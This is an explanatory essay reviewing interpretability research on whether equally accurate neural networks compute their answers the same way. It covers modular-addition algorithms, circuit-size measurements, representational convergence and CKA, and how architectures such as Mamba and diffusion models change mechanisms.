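The procedure that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock adds the two angles. On a 12-number clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Together they make 390°, a full turn plus 30°, and 30° is the position of 1. The network holds coordinates rather than angles, so it has to multiply them:

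cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores each candidate answer c by how closely its point lines up with the result:

Clock score = cos w(a + b − c)

The right answer scores 1, and every other answer scores less.

The other procedure, the Pizza, averages the two points instead of adding their angles. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, at:

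cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The part in the large brackets is a direction, at half the total angle. The factor in front gives the distance from the centre, and if it is negative the midpoint lies on the opposite side. Pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, but not always on the same side. On a clock, 3 + 5 and 9 + 11 both make 8. The first pair has its midpoint in the direction of 4 and the second in the direction of 10. The network's feed-forward layer then doubles the angle, which brings the two sides together, since twice 4 is 8 and twice 10 is 20, which is also 8 on a clock. The resulting score is:

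Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

Doubling the angle requires little more than absolute values, which a feed-forward layer can easily compute. The Clock algorithm also has to multiply, and Zhong and colleagues attribute that step to attention.

The Pizza's extra factor is its weakness. If two numbers are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. On a clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the first pair makes 8 and the second makes 10. The formulas give these scores for three ways of making 8:

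| Sum | Clock: score for 8 | Clock: score for 9 | Pizza: score for 8 | Pizza: score for 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, so in exact arithmetic the Pizza's top answer is always right. For nearly opposite pairs, however, the scores are so close that a small error can change which one is highest. A trained network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in their Pizza network, its accuracy fell from 100% to 32.8%. With three circles, the Pizza network's accuracy was 91.4% and the Clock network's was 100%.

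### What the top answer hides

The two full networks give the same top answers, but Zhong and colleagues found that their scores for the right answer vary in different ways. The score depended strongly on the difference between the two inputs in the Pizza network, as the formula predicts, but not in the Clock network. They summarised this with a measure that is near 0 when that difference accounts for most of the variation in the score, and near 1 when it accounts for little. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

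An evaluator who has a network's output scores can detect this difference without examining any activations, but has to know what pattern to look for. Zhong and colleagues proved that the factor cos(w(a − b)/2) appears whenever a network combines the coordinates of the two points by weighted addition and treats both inputs alike. The scores are evidence that the network averages the points, but they provide little evidence of what it does next.

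The two networks differed in one part of their design. The Clock network had ordinary attention, while the Pizza network always gave both inputs the same fixed weight. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that mixed the two kinds of attention. Those with a larger share of ordinary attention tended to use Clock rather than Pizza, even among networks with 100% accuracy. There are probably other procedures too, since only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

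### Did the trained networks really differ?

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. The researchers grouped the neurons of the feed-forward layer by the circle each responds to, and examined the values entering each group. In both networks these values filled a disc, as they would if both had averaged the points. If the Clock network had already added the angles, its values would have lain on the rim of a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both networks use the same algorithm and that the Clock doesn't arise in ordinary training.

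They did find a different arrangement in a third design, which passes the two points to the feed-forward layer side by side instead of adding them first. Its values formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which preserves the position of each input separately. Networks trained on this task can therefore differ in what they represent, but the two that Zhong and colleagues chose may not differ in this way.

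This objection weakens the claim that one network adds angles while the other averages points, but it doesn't remove the difference in their scores. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured the input to the feed-forward layer, while Zhong and colleagues measured the network's final output, and two networks could match on the first and differ on the second. The computation in between was also less certain than the formulas suggest. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Zhong and colleagues listed the feed-forward layer's outputs for every input to check that it doubles the angle, which shows what the layer computes but not how.

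Whether two models use the same algorithm can depend on how much detail the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes the Clock and the Pizza as versions of a single algorithm that differ in how they use a circle. In both, each circle narrows the answer to a set of candidates that are close together on that circle, and the network combines circles until one candidate stands out. This description and the more detailed one can both be correct. The more detailed one is useful for evaluating a model if it predicts different failures, and here it does, because only a Pizza should be most fragile on nearly opposite pairs.

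### Equal accuracy, different circuits

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared larger sets of networks in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They began with 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward in hidden units. Each had six hidden units and learned to classify the number of ones so far as odd or even after each digit of a six-digit binary sequence. All 30 were 100% accurate.

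To find out which units carried the running result, He and colleagues used a form of activation patching. They gave a network two different beginnings of a sequence, a base and a donor, patched some units from the donor run into the base run, and let the network continue. The swap succeeded if the final answer was the one the donor called for. If μ(S) is the success rate for a set of units S, the circuit size is the number of units in the smallest set that beats a chosen threshold τ:

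M = min { |S| : μ(S) > τ }

With a threshold of 90%, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

They then applied the same method to the attention heads of OpenAI's GPT-2 small and five models from a Stanford project, which trained the same architecture with one recipe and five random seeds. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". All six models preferred the right name on 98.9% to 99.8% of prompts. At the 90% threshold, GPT-2 small needed three heads and each of the other five needed two.

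Larger models also needed different numbers of attention heads for the same task. Three Qwen2.5 models could all recall the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed exactly two heads, while the 0.5-billion and 3-billion models needed exactly three, so circuit size doesn't simply grow with model size.

### Does a different count mean a different mechanism?

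These results are good evidence that models with equal accuracy can have different circuits, but the counts alone can't show whether the models follow different procedures.

Part of the problem is the threshold. The best success rates for four of the GPT-2 models were:

| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Heads needed at 90% | Heads needed at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
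| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |

Seeds 49 and 81 have the same count at a 90% threshold but different counts at 95%. In one of the seed models, the count at 95% went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy hardly changed. The success rates are more informative than the counts. GPT-2 small's best pair succeeded less than half the time, while the best pair in every seed model succeeded more than 90% of the time, so that difference doesn't depend on where He and colleagues set the threshold.

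Measurement error adds to the problem. He et al. simulated the usual practice of testing each set of heads on a batch of prompts and reading off the count. They set the threshold half a percentage point above the true success rate of the best set, which made the claimed circuit size false. The method accepted this false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

Two models can follow the same procedure even if accurate counts of their components differ. If one attention head is replaced with two copies, each adding half of the original's output to the residual stream, the sum is unchanged, so the network follows the same steps and gives the same probabilities on every input. But swapping one copy now has only half the effect, so the count may rise from one to two. The recurrent networks could differ in a similar way, with some spreading the odd-or-even result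 over two units and others over three. The seed models also look more alike than their different heads suggest, because the smallest sufficient pair in each had one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10.

Counts can also vary from question to question within a single model. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied two-hop questions in three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. One question leads from The Lion King to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a prompt that asked only for the first step, such as the main character of The Lion King. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, "Simba", to "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest subset that changed the preference had one to six neurons, depending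 on the question. In Llama 3.2 1B, seven of the ten questions whose answer changed had two subsets that shared no neurons and could each change the preference alone. Finding neurons that can change an answer isn't the same as finding those that normally produce it, but the range is a reason not to treat a small difference in counts as a difference in procedure.

### When no behavioural test can tell two networks apart

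He and colleagues also worked out when an experiment can establish a claim about a mechanism at all. Their idea is to look for the closest rival, meaning a mechanism for which the claim is false but which gives results as similar as possible to the real one. If a rival gives identical results in every permitted experiment, no amount of data can establish the claim. They measure the separation between the real mechanism θ and its rivals θ′ with an information distance:

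D* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′))

Here a is a permitted experiment, Pₐ(θ) is the probability distribution over its results under θ, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two such distributions. The researcher chooses w, the share of trials given to each experiment, to distinguish θ as well as possible from the closest alternative.

A test that always accepts the claim when it is true, and wrongly accepts it with probability at most α, needs at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average. With α = 5% and D* = 0.01, this minimum is about 300 trials. If D* = 0, a test that wrongly accepts the claim at most 5% of the time also accepts it at most 5% of the time when it is true, however many trials it runs.

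He and colleagues built two networks that give the same answers by different computations. One has four units that feed back into each other. At each step, every unit computes whether an odd number of the other three were on, with some chance of error. The other network is a chain without feedback, in which each unit correctly copies the one before it 69.7% of the time. The experimenter sets one unit and reads an output two steps later.

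In the chain, the output matches the input if both copies are right or both are wrong. The probability of this is 0.697² + 0.303², or about 0.578. In the feedback network, the input reaches the output by three routes, one through each of the other units. The starting state of every other unit reaches the output by two routes and cancels out. With the error rates He and colleagues chose, the output again matches the input with a probability of 0.578, whatever state the other units start in.

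No number of these trials can show which network is which, or that the feedback network has integrated information, a measure of how much a system loses when it is cut into parts. The feedback network has 0.28 bits of integrated information and the chain has none. Integrated information theory, a contested theory of consciousness, identifies this quantity with consciousness.

The result depends on the two-step delay. If the experimenter reads the output after one step or three, the networks behave differently. Recording a single internal unit also distinguishes them, with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

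A more general construction works for any chosen number of steps. It gives each step of a recurrent network its own layer of units, creating a network without feedback that produces the same final output. According to *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), a recording of a system's outputs matches the system for one sequence of inputs, a feed-forward copy matches it for every sequence up to a fixed length, and an ideal table of stored outputs could match it for all sequences.

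### Which differences could more testing reveal?

Equal benchmark scores are a much weaker match than the one He and colleagues constructed. Their recurrent networks agreed on the 64 possible six-digit sequences but might have differed on longer ones. They built the GPT-2 prompts from 12 sentence templates, so those models might also have differed on other sentences. A model that has memorised "Dallas, therefore Austin" would answer some other questions differently from one that first works out that Dallas is in Texas. In these cases, better questions or access to the scores could reveal a difference that the evaluator missed.

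For modular addition, an evaluator can test all 3,481 input pairs. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, so testing alone cannot show that two language models always agree. Two models trained separately will almost certainly assign different probabilities to the next token on some prompt, but that difference is not enough to determine what each one computes.

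Even in principle, an evaluator can't use behaviour to distinguish between mechanisms that agree on every permitted test. The split attention head is one example. To tell such mechanisms apart, the evaluator needs to look inside the model, or at least have reasons to consider some mechanisms more plausible than others. The standard that He and colleagues set is demanding, because their tests have to hold against every rival mechanism, including ones that nobody would expect training to produce. By ordinary standards, behaviour can still count as evidence. If a model answers thousands of new two-hop questions correctly, a table of stored answers becomes a very implausible explanation, though it remains formally possible.

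Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that in small trained networks, many different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Narrower claims are easier to establish. He et al. needed only 100 interventions to certify that some set of three heads was enough for Qwen2.5 3B to recall capitals, but 331,456 to rule out every pair.

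## Do separately trained models come to reason alike?

Networks with equal accuracy can have different circuits, but training might still push large models towards similar circuits as they improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their design, training data or objective. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real objects. In the analogy, the shadows are the images and text a model learns from.

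The hypothesis is about representations, the activation vectors a model produces for a set of inputs. It does not directly address how a model gets from those vectors to an answer, so it could be true of models that reason differently.

### The case for shared representations

The dimensions of two models' activation vectors don't correspond, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each model represents as similar. For each input, they found the k other inputs with the nearest activations in each model, then calculated the share of these neighbours that the two models had in common. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were more alike by this measure.

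They also gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and their captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation available, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions to complicated ones. They also prove convergence for an idealised learner that sets the similarity of two observations a and b to their pointwise mutual information:

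similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If every image and every caption corresponds to exactly one event in the world, these probabilities are the same for images and captions, and so are the similarities. Real captions leave out most of what is in an image, and Huh and colleagues accept that the proof doesn't cover such cases.

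Measured agreement between vision and language models was also modest, reaching 0.16 out of a possible 1. With ten neighbours per input, this means the models shared fewer than two on average. The score is well above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance for a set of 1,024 inputs, but most of the models' neighbours still differed.

### The same steps in different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for convergence in the circuits themselves. They traced circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia research models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using checkpoints from throughout training. One task, which He and colleagues later gave to GPT-2, was to complete a sentence in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives a drink to someone.

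In the 160-million-parameter model, the procedure has three steps. Some attention heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use this information to direct attention away from "John". A last group copies the remaining name to the output, helped by heads that lower the repeated name's score.

The heads doing this work changed during training. Head 6 in layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, and other heads took its place. Tigges and colleagues then measured the share of each step that came from the expected types of head. The shares stayed stable once the circuit had formed, and were generally above 50%. The larger models used nearly the same steps, but they also had a type of head for detecting repeated names that the 160-million-parameter model lacked.

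This is good evidence that models can share a mechanism even when their circuits have different components. However, the Pythia models share an architecture, a dataset and a training setup, so the result doesn't show that models from different companies would share a mechanism too. Tigges and colleagues checked the procedure in detail only for the name task, and they warn that models may be less consistent on harder tasks, which allow more ways of reaching the answer.

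### Similar outputs from different architectures

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) varied the architecture and kept the data fixed. They trained 18 small models, six each of the transformer, Mamba and RWKV architectures. Mamba and RWKV carry a running state forward through the text instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. For each of six random seeds, all three architectures received the same text in the same order. The comparison also included existing Pythia and GPT-2 models, for a total of 1,418 checkpoints.

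At each checkpoint, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for words in ordinary sentences with n-gram probabilities. An n-gram probability estimates how likely a word is given the n − 1 words before it, using counts from the training text. With n = 1, it is the word's frequency. In all the models, predictions tracked word frequency first, then pairs of words, then longer sequences. From step 80 of 4,000 onwards, the log-probabilities from the three new sets of models had a correlation of at least 0.93.

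This evidence is about outputs, not internal reasoning. Mamba and RWKV don't have the attention heads that Tigges and colleagues traced, so they can't be using the same circuit. Developers train all these models to predict human text, so good models should give similar probabilities however they compute them. A conference abstract, *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, reports that outputs also grew more alike during training in 1.7-billion-parameter models that differed only in random seed, data order or data subset.

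### What centered kernel alignment measures

To compare activations directly, many researchers use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). The researcher runs both models on the same n inputs and puts the activations from one layer of each into the matrices X and Y, with one row per input. After subtracting each column's average, the researcher computes:

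CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two models have the same pattern of similarities between inputs, and 0 if their activations are uncorrelated. If each activation were a single number, CKA would be the square of the ordinary correlation. It ignores rotations of the activation space and changes in overall scale, so it can compare models whose vectors have different layouts and lengths.

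CKA also doesn't measure how later layers use the activations. Suppose two models both represent four inputs as (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), so their CKA is 1. If the next layer uses only the first number in one model and only the second number in the other, the models will still give different answers.

A low score can be misleading too. If the second model's first number were ten times as large, CKA would fall to 0.71, even though the model's next layer could divide that number by ten and then compute exactly what the first model does.

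### How much similarity is chance?

CKA can be high even for unrelated activations. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the score expected by chance grows with the number of dimensions d relative to the number of inputs n. For independent random noise that is equally strong in every dimension, it is about d/(n + d), or 0.91 with 2,000 dimensions and 200 inputs. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, which lowers the chance level, but wider models can still look more alike merely because they are wider. Deeper models can also look more alike by chance, because researchers often report the best score over all pairs of layers and deeper models have more pairs.

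Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that its activations no longer belong to the same inputs as the other's. They recompute the score many times and take a high value τ from the shuffled results, usually the 95th percentile. The calibrated score is:

calibrated score = max(0, (raw score − τ) / (1 − τ))

A raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.5 if τ is 0.8, but stays at 0.89 if τ is 0.1.

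Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

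Two replies from autumn 2026 argue that models converge more broadly, or at least that they could. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares the shortest network of links that joins all the inputs in each model. The overlap between these networks also grew with model size after calibration, but the trend weakened when the links had to match in length too. The paper concludes that models come to agree on which inputs are related, even across the whole dataset, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

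Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that such a network always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the model pairs they studied, about 88% of the links shared by both models were of this kind, so the measure that You and colleagues used mostly repeats nearest-neighbour overlap. But Shi and colleagues also found that calibrating the best CKA score over all layers can remove a real trend, because the best score expected by chance rises with the number of dimensions a model uses. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend with language-model size kept its direction. They consider global convergence an open question.

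Few researchers in this debate doubt that some convergence occurs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence "already overwhelming", but accepts that researchers disagree about what models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an objection that matters more for reasoning. It argues that researchers need to study how a representation works within the whole system, as well as whether it is similar across models.

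### Testing convergence on reasoning problems

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tried to find out whether models with similar representations also reason alike. They ran 16 language models from eight families on 800 problems, 200 each from benchmarks of mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The main comparisons average raw CKA over the 91 pairs formed by 14 of the models:

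| Comparison | CKA | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved by few models or by most | 0–4 of 14 models: 0.897 | 10–14 of 14 models: 0.830 |
| The same for mathematics only | Hard: 0.76 | Easy: 0.89 |
| Layers before and after the "decision" | Before: 0.875 | After: 0.274 |
| Middle and deep layers | Middle: 0.944 | Deep: 0.917 |
| Untrained and trained models | Untrained: 0.864 | Trained: 0.612 |

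Usama and Chang found that, except in mathematics, models were more alike on the problems they failed than on those they solved. This is the opposite of what one would expect if models became more alike by representing the world correctly. They suggest that on hard problems attention spreads over the whole prompt, which leaves each model with a similar blend of the input. In the six models they checked, attention was more spread out on harder problems, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.48 in absolute value. This doesn't establish the cause. Longer prompts also allow attention to spread further, so the result could partly reflect the length of the problems.

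Usama and Chang propose that mathematics has few correct algorithms, so successful models have to use similar ones. They thought of this explanation after seeing the result, so it would be useful to test it on formal logic, where it predicts the same reversal.

The overall difference between hard and easy problems is probably not due only to CKA's chance level. The two groups are similar in size (201 and 224 problems), and nearest-neighbour overlap, which has a much lower chance level, is also higher for the hard problems, at 0.645 compared with 0.584. (The paper gives the same two values for five and ten neighbours, so at least one of the descriptions is probably wrong.) The results for single benchmarks are less certain, because each benchmark has only 200 problems to split by difficulty and smaller groups have a higher chance level. If activations varied equally along 50 directions, the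 chance CKA would be about 0.56 for 40 problems and 0.29 for 120. Unequal groups could therefore create a gap in either direction, although Usama and Chang report that the mathematics exception also appeared with two other measures.

### Do the later layers really diverge?

The fall from 0.875 to 0.274 is the main evidence that models encode a problem similarly and then compute the answer differently. Usama and Chang define the decision layer as the first layer where a probe can predict, better than chance, whether the model will answer correctly. But a probe could do this by detecting signs that a problem is easy, long before the model has settled on an answer, so the layers after that point are not necessarily where the model reasons.

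The 0.274 value is also hard to reconcile with 0.917 for deep layers, since the layers after the decision are by definition the later ones. Even if 0.274 is right, two models could reach the same conclusion by the same steps and then diverge when they convert it into a token. The last layers have to prepare a token from the model's own vocabulary, and vocabularies differ between model families.

High CKA does not by itself show shared knowledge, because the untrained models score higher than trained models despite having learned nothing. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the transformer architecture and that training makes models less similar. The inputs may also contribute, because problems from the four benchmarks look different. If two models' activations encoded only which benchmark a problem came from, with every benchmark equally far from the others, their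 CKA would be 1 even if neither model had begun to solve the problems.

Usama and Chang also argue that models share information about correctness without using it. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether its answers would be right, then used it to predict another model's success. The probe was correct 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome, so it found little shared information. When they removed the corresponding directions from the activations, only 1.5% of answers changed, or 5.5% in a second test on more problems. Removing directions that barely predict success would be expected to have little effect. Information about whether an answer is likely to be right also differs from the information needed to work it out, which a model could depend on heavily.

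### What separately trained models probably share

The best-supported similarity is in how models encode their input. The evidence includes the neighbour results and stitching experiments, in which researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple learned map. Huh and colleagues describe an experiment on vision models in which early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Stitching is stronger evidence than CKA because the second network has to use the activations it receives.

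Separately trained models may also develop similar components. In most of the Pythia models that Tigges and colleagues studied, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training. If B followed A earlier in the text, these heads make B more likely the next time A appears. Because this is useful for many tasks, separately trained transformers could plausibly all develop induction heads, even if they combine them with other components in different ways.

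When researchers find a circuit in one model, it is therefore reasonable to guess that another model has a similar one, but they have to patch the second model's activations to check. There is little evidence that this guess holds for harder reasoning. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models could do, and Usama and Chang compared activations without tracing the steps between them. Neither result shows whether large models from different companies solve a difficult problem in the same way.

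## Does architecture change how a model computes its answers?

Architecture does change how small models compute their answers when they are trained under matched conditions, most clearly in how they retrieve information from earlier in the text. The evidence is weaker for the large models that companies release, because their architecture varies together with their training data and recipe. Michaelov and colleagues found closely matching word probabilities in transformers and Mamba models, but this is evidence only about the models' outputs, not about how they compute them.

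### A transformer and a Mamba model on one task

Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, invented 1,000 entities and gave each one values for 20 attributes, much as people have heights and ages. The training data contained all of these values. It also contained comparison questions, such as which of five people is the tallest, but these covered only 90% of the entities. The test questions compared the other 10%, so a model had to apply a familiar procedure to entities it had never compared.

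Some models learned to give only the answer, and others learned to write out the five values first. The transformer did well on the held-out entities when it wrote out the values, and a curve fitted to its accuracy plateaus at about 92%. A Mamba model with the same number of parameters had near-zero accuracy on those entities with or without written steps, although it had perfect accuracy on the familiar ones.

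Without written steps, the transformer didn't do well either. Its fitted curves level off at 27% accuracy for the largest value and 23% for the smallest, while picking one of the five names at random would give 20%. Mamba scored below 20%, so it wasn't guessing among the five names.

Pengmei and colleagues conclude that a model needs something in the transformer's design to benefit from written steps. One Mamba model, tested on one task and trained on one dataset, is weak support for such a general claim. They examined activations only in the transformers, so we know that the architecture mattered under this training recipe, but we don't know what the Mamba model was computing.

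Writing out steps changed the transformer's internal computation. Without written steps, a probe could read the answer only from the middle layers onwards, and patching showed that the answer depended on particular activations in layers 1 to 7. With them, the probe could read the answer at every layer, and the answer did not depend on any single token's activations. The transformer also took time to learn to use its steps. Partway through training, it often wrote wrong values but still gave the right answer, and this became rare only later.

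Writing out intermediate steps didn't remove every limit of the transformer. When the task was to find the one entity that met two conditions, the transformer could list the candidates for each condition correctly but named the right entity only 1% of the time.

### Looking back or keeping a summary

Attention stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so the store grows with the text and a later token can look up any entry. Mamba is a state-space model. It reads one token at a time and updates a state of fixed size:

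sₜ = Aₜ sₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ sₜ

Here xₜ is the layer's input at token t, sₜ is the state and yₜ is the output. In Mamba, the matrices A, B and C depend on the current token, so the model can keep some information and let the rest fade. But the state stays the same size no matter how many tokens the model has processed.

Suppose the state is a single number, with A = 0.9 and B = 1. If the inputs are 4 and then 2, the state is 0.9 × 4 + 2, or 5.6. If they are 2 and then 3.8, the state is 0.9 × 2 + 3.8, which is also 5.6. The two histories can't be distinguished from the state alone, whereas attention would still store both inputs separately. Real states contain many numbers, so such collisions require much more text. A collision is probably not what went wrong for the Mamba model on the comparison task, where a question and its written steps came to only about 15 tokens.

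*Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 models trained from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens. Some had only Mamba layers, some had only attention layers, and the rest had both. Models with similar designs scored similarly on recalling information from a passage, and design made less difference to common-sense reasoning scores. The attention layers could look back only 2,000 tokens, so none of these models was an ordinary transformer.

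In hybrids that alternated Mamba and attention layers, the two kinds of layer came to produce similar output vectors, because each processed the other's output. Hybrids that ran them in parallel on the same input kept the outputs more distinct and were better at recall from long passages. Lee and colleagues suspect that the more distinct outputs explain the better recall.

Training data can make up for some of the difference in recall. Recall improved more with further training on text containing paraphrased passages than with DeciMamba, a version of Mamba modified to handle longer text.

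### How models retrieve a stored pair

*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) examined how different architectures solve a task called associative recall. The model reads a list of pairs, such as A 4, B 7, C 2, then sees one of the letters again and has to give its number. Transformers and a recurrent design called Based solved the task fully, Mamba and DeltaNet came close, and H3 and Hyena failed.

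Interventions on the activations revealed two procedures. Transformers and Based join each pair as they read it. When they reach the 7, they add information about the preceding B to the 7's vector, so that the model can retrieve the 7 when B reappears. This is the induction mechanism described earlier. Most of the state-space models seem to leave the pairs unjoined until the letter reappears, and then try to work out the association in a single layer.

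Mamba also uses induction, but it joins the pairs with a short convolution rather than through its state. This convolution, part of each Mamba layer, mixes each token with the few just before it. On a related task with a hierarchical structure, a Mamba model trained without the convolutions learned a form of induction closer to attention's. So we can't infer the mechanism from an architecture's name, since a small component that few people would mention in describing Mamba determined how it did the task.

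*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) found that transformers and state-space models trained on ordinary text both retrieve information through a procedure called gather-and-aggregate. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) illustrates it with a list containing the line "scallops:50". A gather head collects "scallops" and "50" into the vector for the line break. To retrieve the number for scallops later, an aggregate head searches the line breaks and extracts the 50. Transformers do this with sharp attention patterns. State-space models have no attention, but some of their components approximate the same two steps more smoothly and less exactly.

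Recurrent layers behave differently when a model also has attention. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) studied three released hybrids, Jamba-Mini and two sizes of RecurrentGemma. When they ablated the attention layers, retrieval accuracy fell to 0%, and better prompting didn't help. With only 15% of the attention heads left, retrieval was still nearly perfect, and the models kept 84% of their performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Models made entirely of state-space layers, which are recurrent, can do some retrieval, so the recurrent layers in a hybrid probably never learn to retrieve because attention does it better from the start.

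In the controlled tests of *Retrievit* (2026), hybrids beat both transformers and pure state-space models at finding a short sequence of tokens in the context, and they needed less training data to learn the task. Transformers remained best at retrieval by position. The paper attributes these results to state-space layers, which give each token a vector that reflects nearby tokens. This helps to match a sequence but hinders the exact two-step lookup that retrieval by position requires.

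### From left-to-right text to filling in blanks

Another way to isolate a design change is to make it in an already trained model. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several passes, and every position can use the text on both sides.

*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two autoregressive models with diffusion models that other researchers had made from them by further training: Qwen2.5-7B with Dream, and Llama 2 7B with DiffuLLaMA. The models in each pair have the same layers.

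In two of the tasks, the earlier text is enough to find the answer. These were the name task with Mary and John, and completing a range of years with a later year. The other two depend on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers into a sum that reaches a target, and in infilling it has to supply a phrase missing from the middle of a passage. For each pair and task, the researchers took 500 problems that both models solved, ranked the edges with EAP-IG, and kept the top 1,000 in each model. They also calculated the average layer of the important components:

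average layer = Σ l Aₗ / Σ Aₗ

Aₗ is the total attribution score of the components in layer l. If a quarter of the total were in layer 8 and the rest in layer 4, the average would be 5.

| Task | Models | Edge overlap (Jaccard) | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Qwen, Dream | 0.193 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Names | Llama, DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Years | Qwen, Dream | 0.290 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
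| Years | Llama, DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen, Dream | 0.008 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | Llama, DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen, Dream | 0.225 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Infilling | Llama, DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

Part of the circuit for names remained after the conversion. Qwen and Dream shared about 324 of their 1,000 edges, an overlap of 0.193. Ablating the shared edges cut accuracy to 28.1%, while ablating the same number of randomly chosen unshared edges left it at 92.4%. On Countdown, the two models shared only about 16 edges. Dream also solved 47.7% of the Countdown problems, compared with 23.6% for Qwen.

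Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves circuits on tasks where earlier text is enough and reorganises them where the answer depends on the whole sequence. The changes in layer depth support this better than the overlap in circuit edges does. On Countdown and infilling, the important components moved 9 to 12 layers earlier in both model pairs. They moved 4 to 6 layers earlier on the year task and slightly later on names. But Qwen and Dream shared more edges on infilling than on names, and Llama and DiffuLLaMA shared few on any task.

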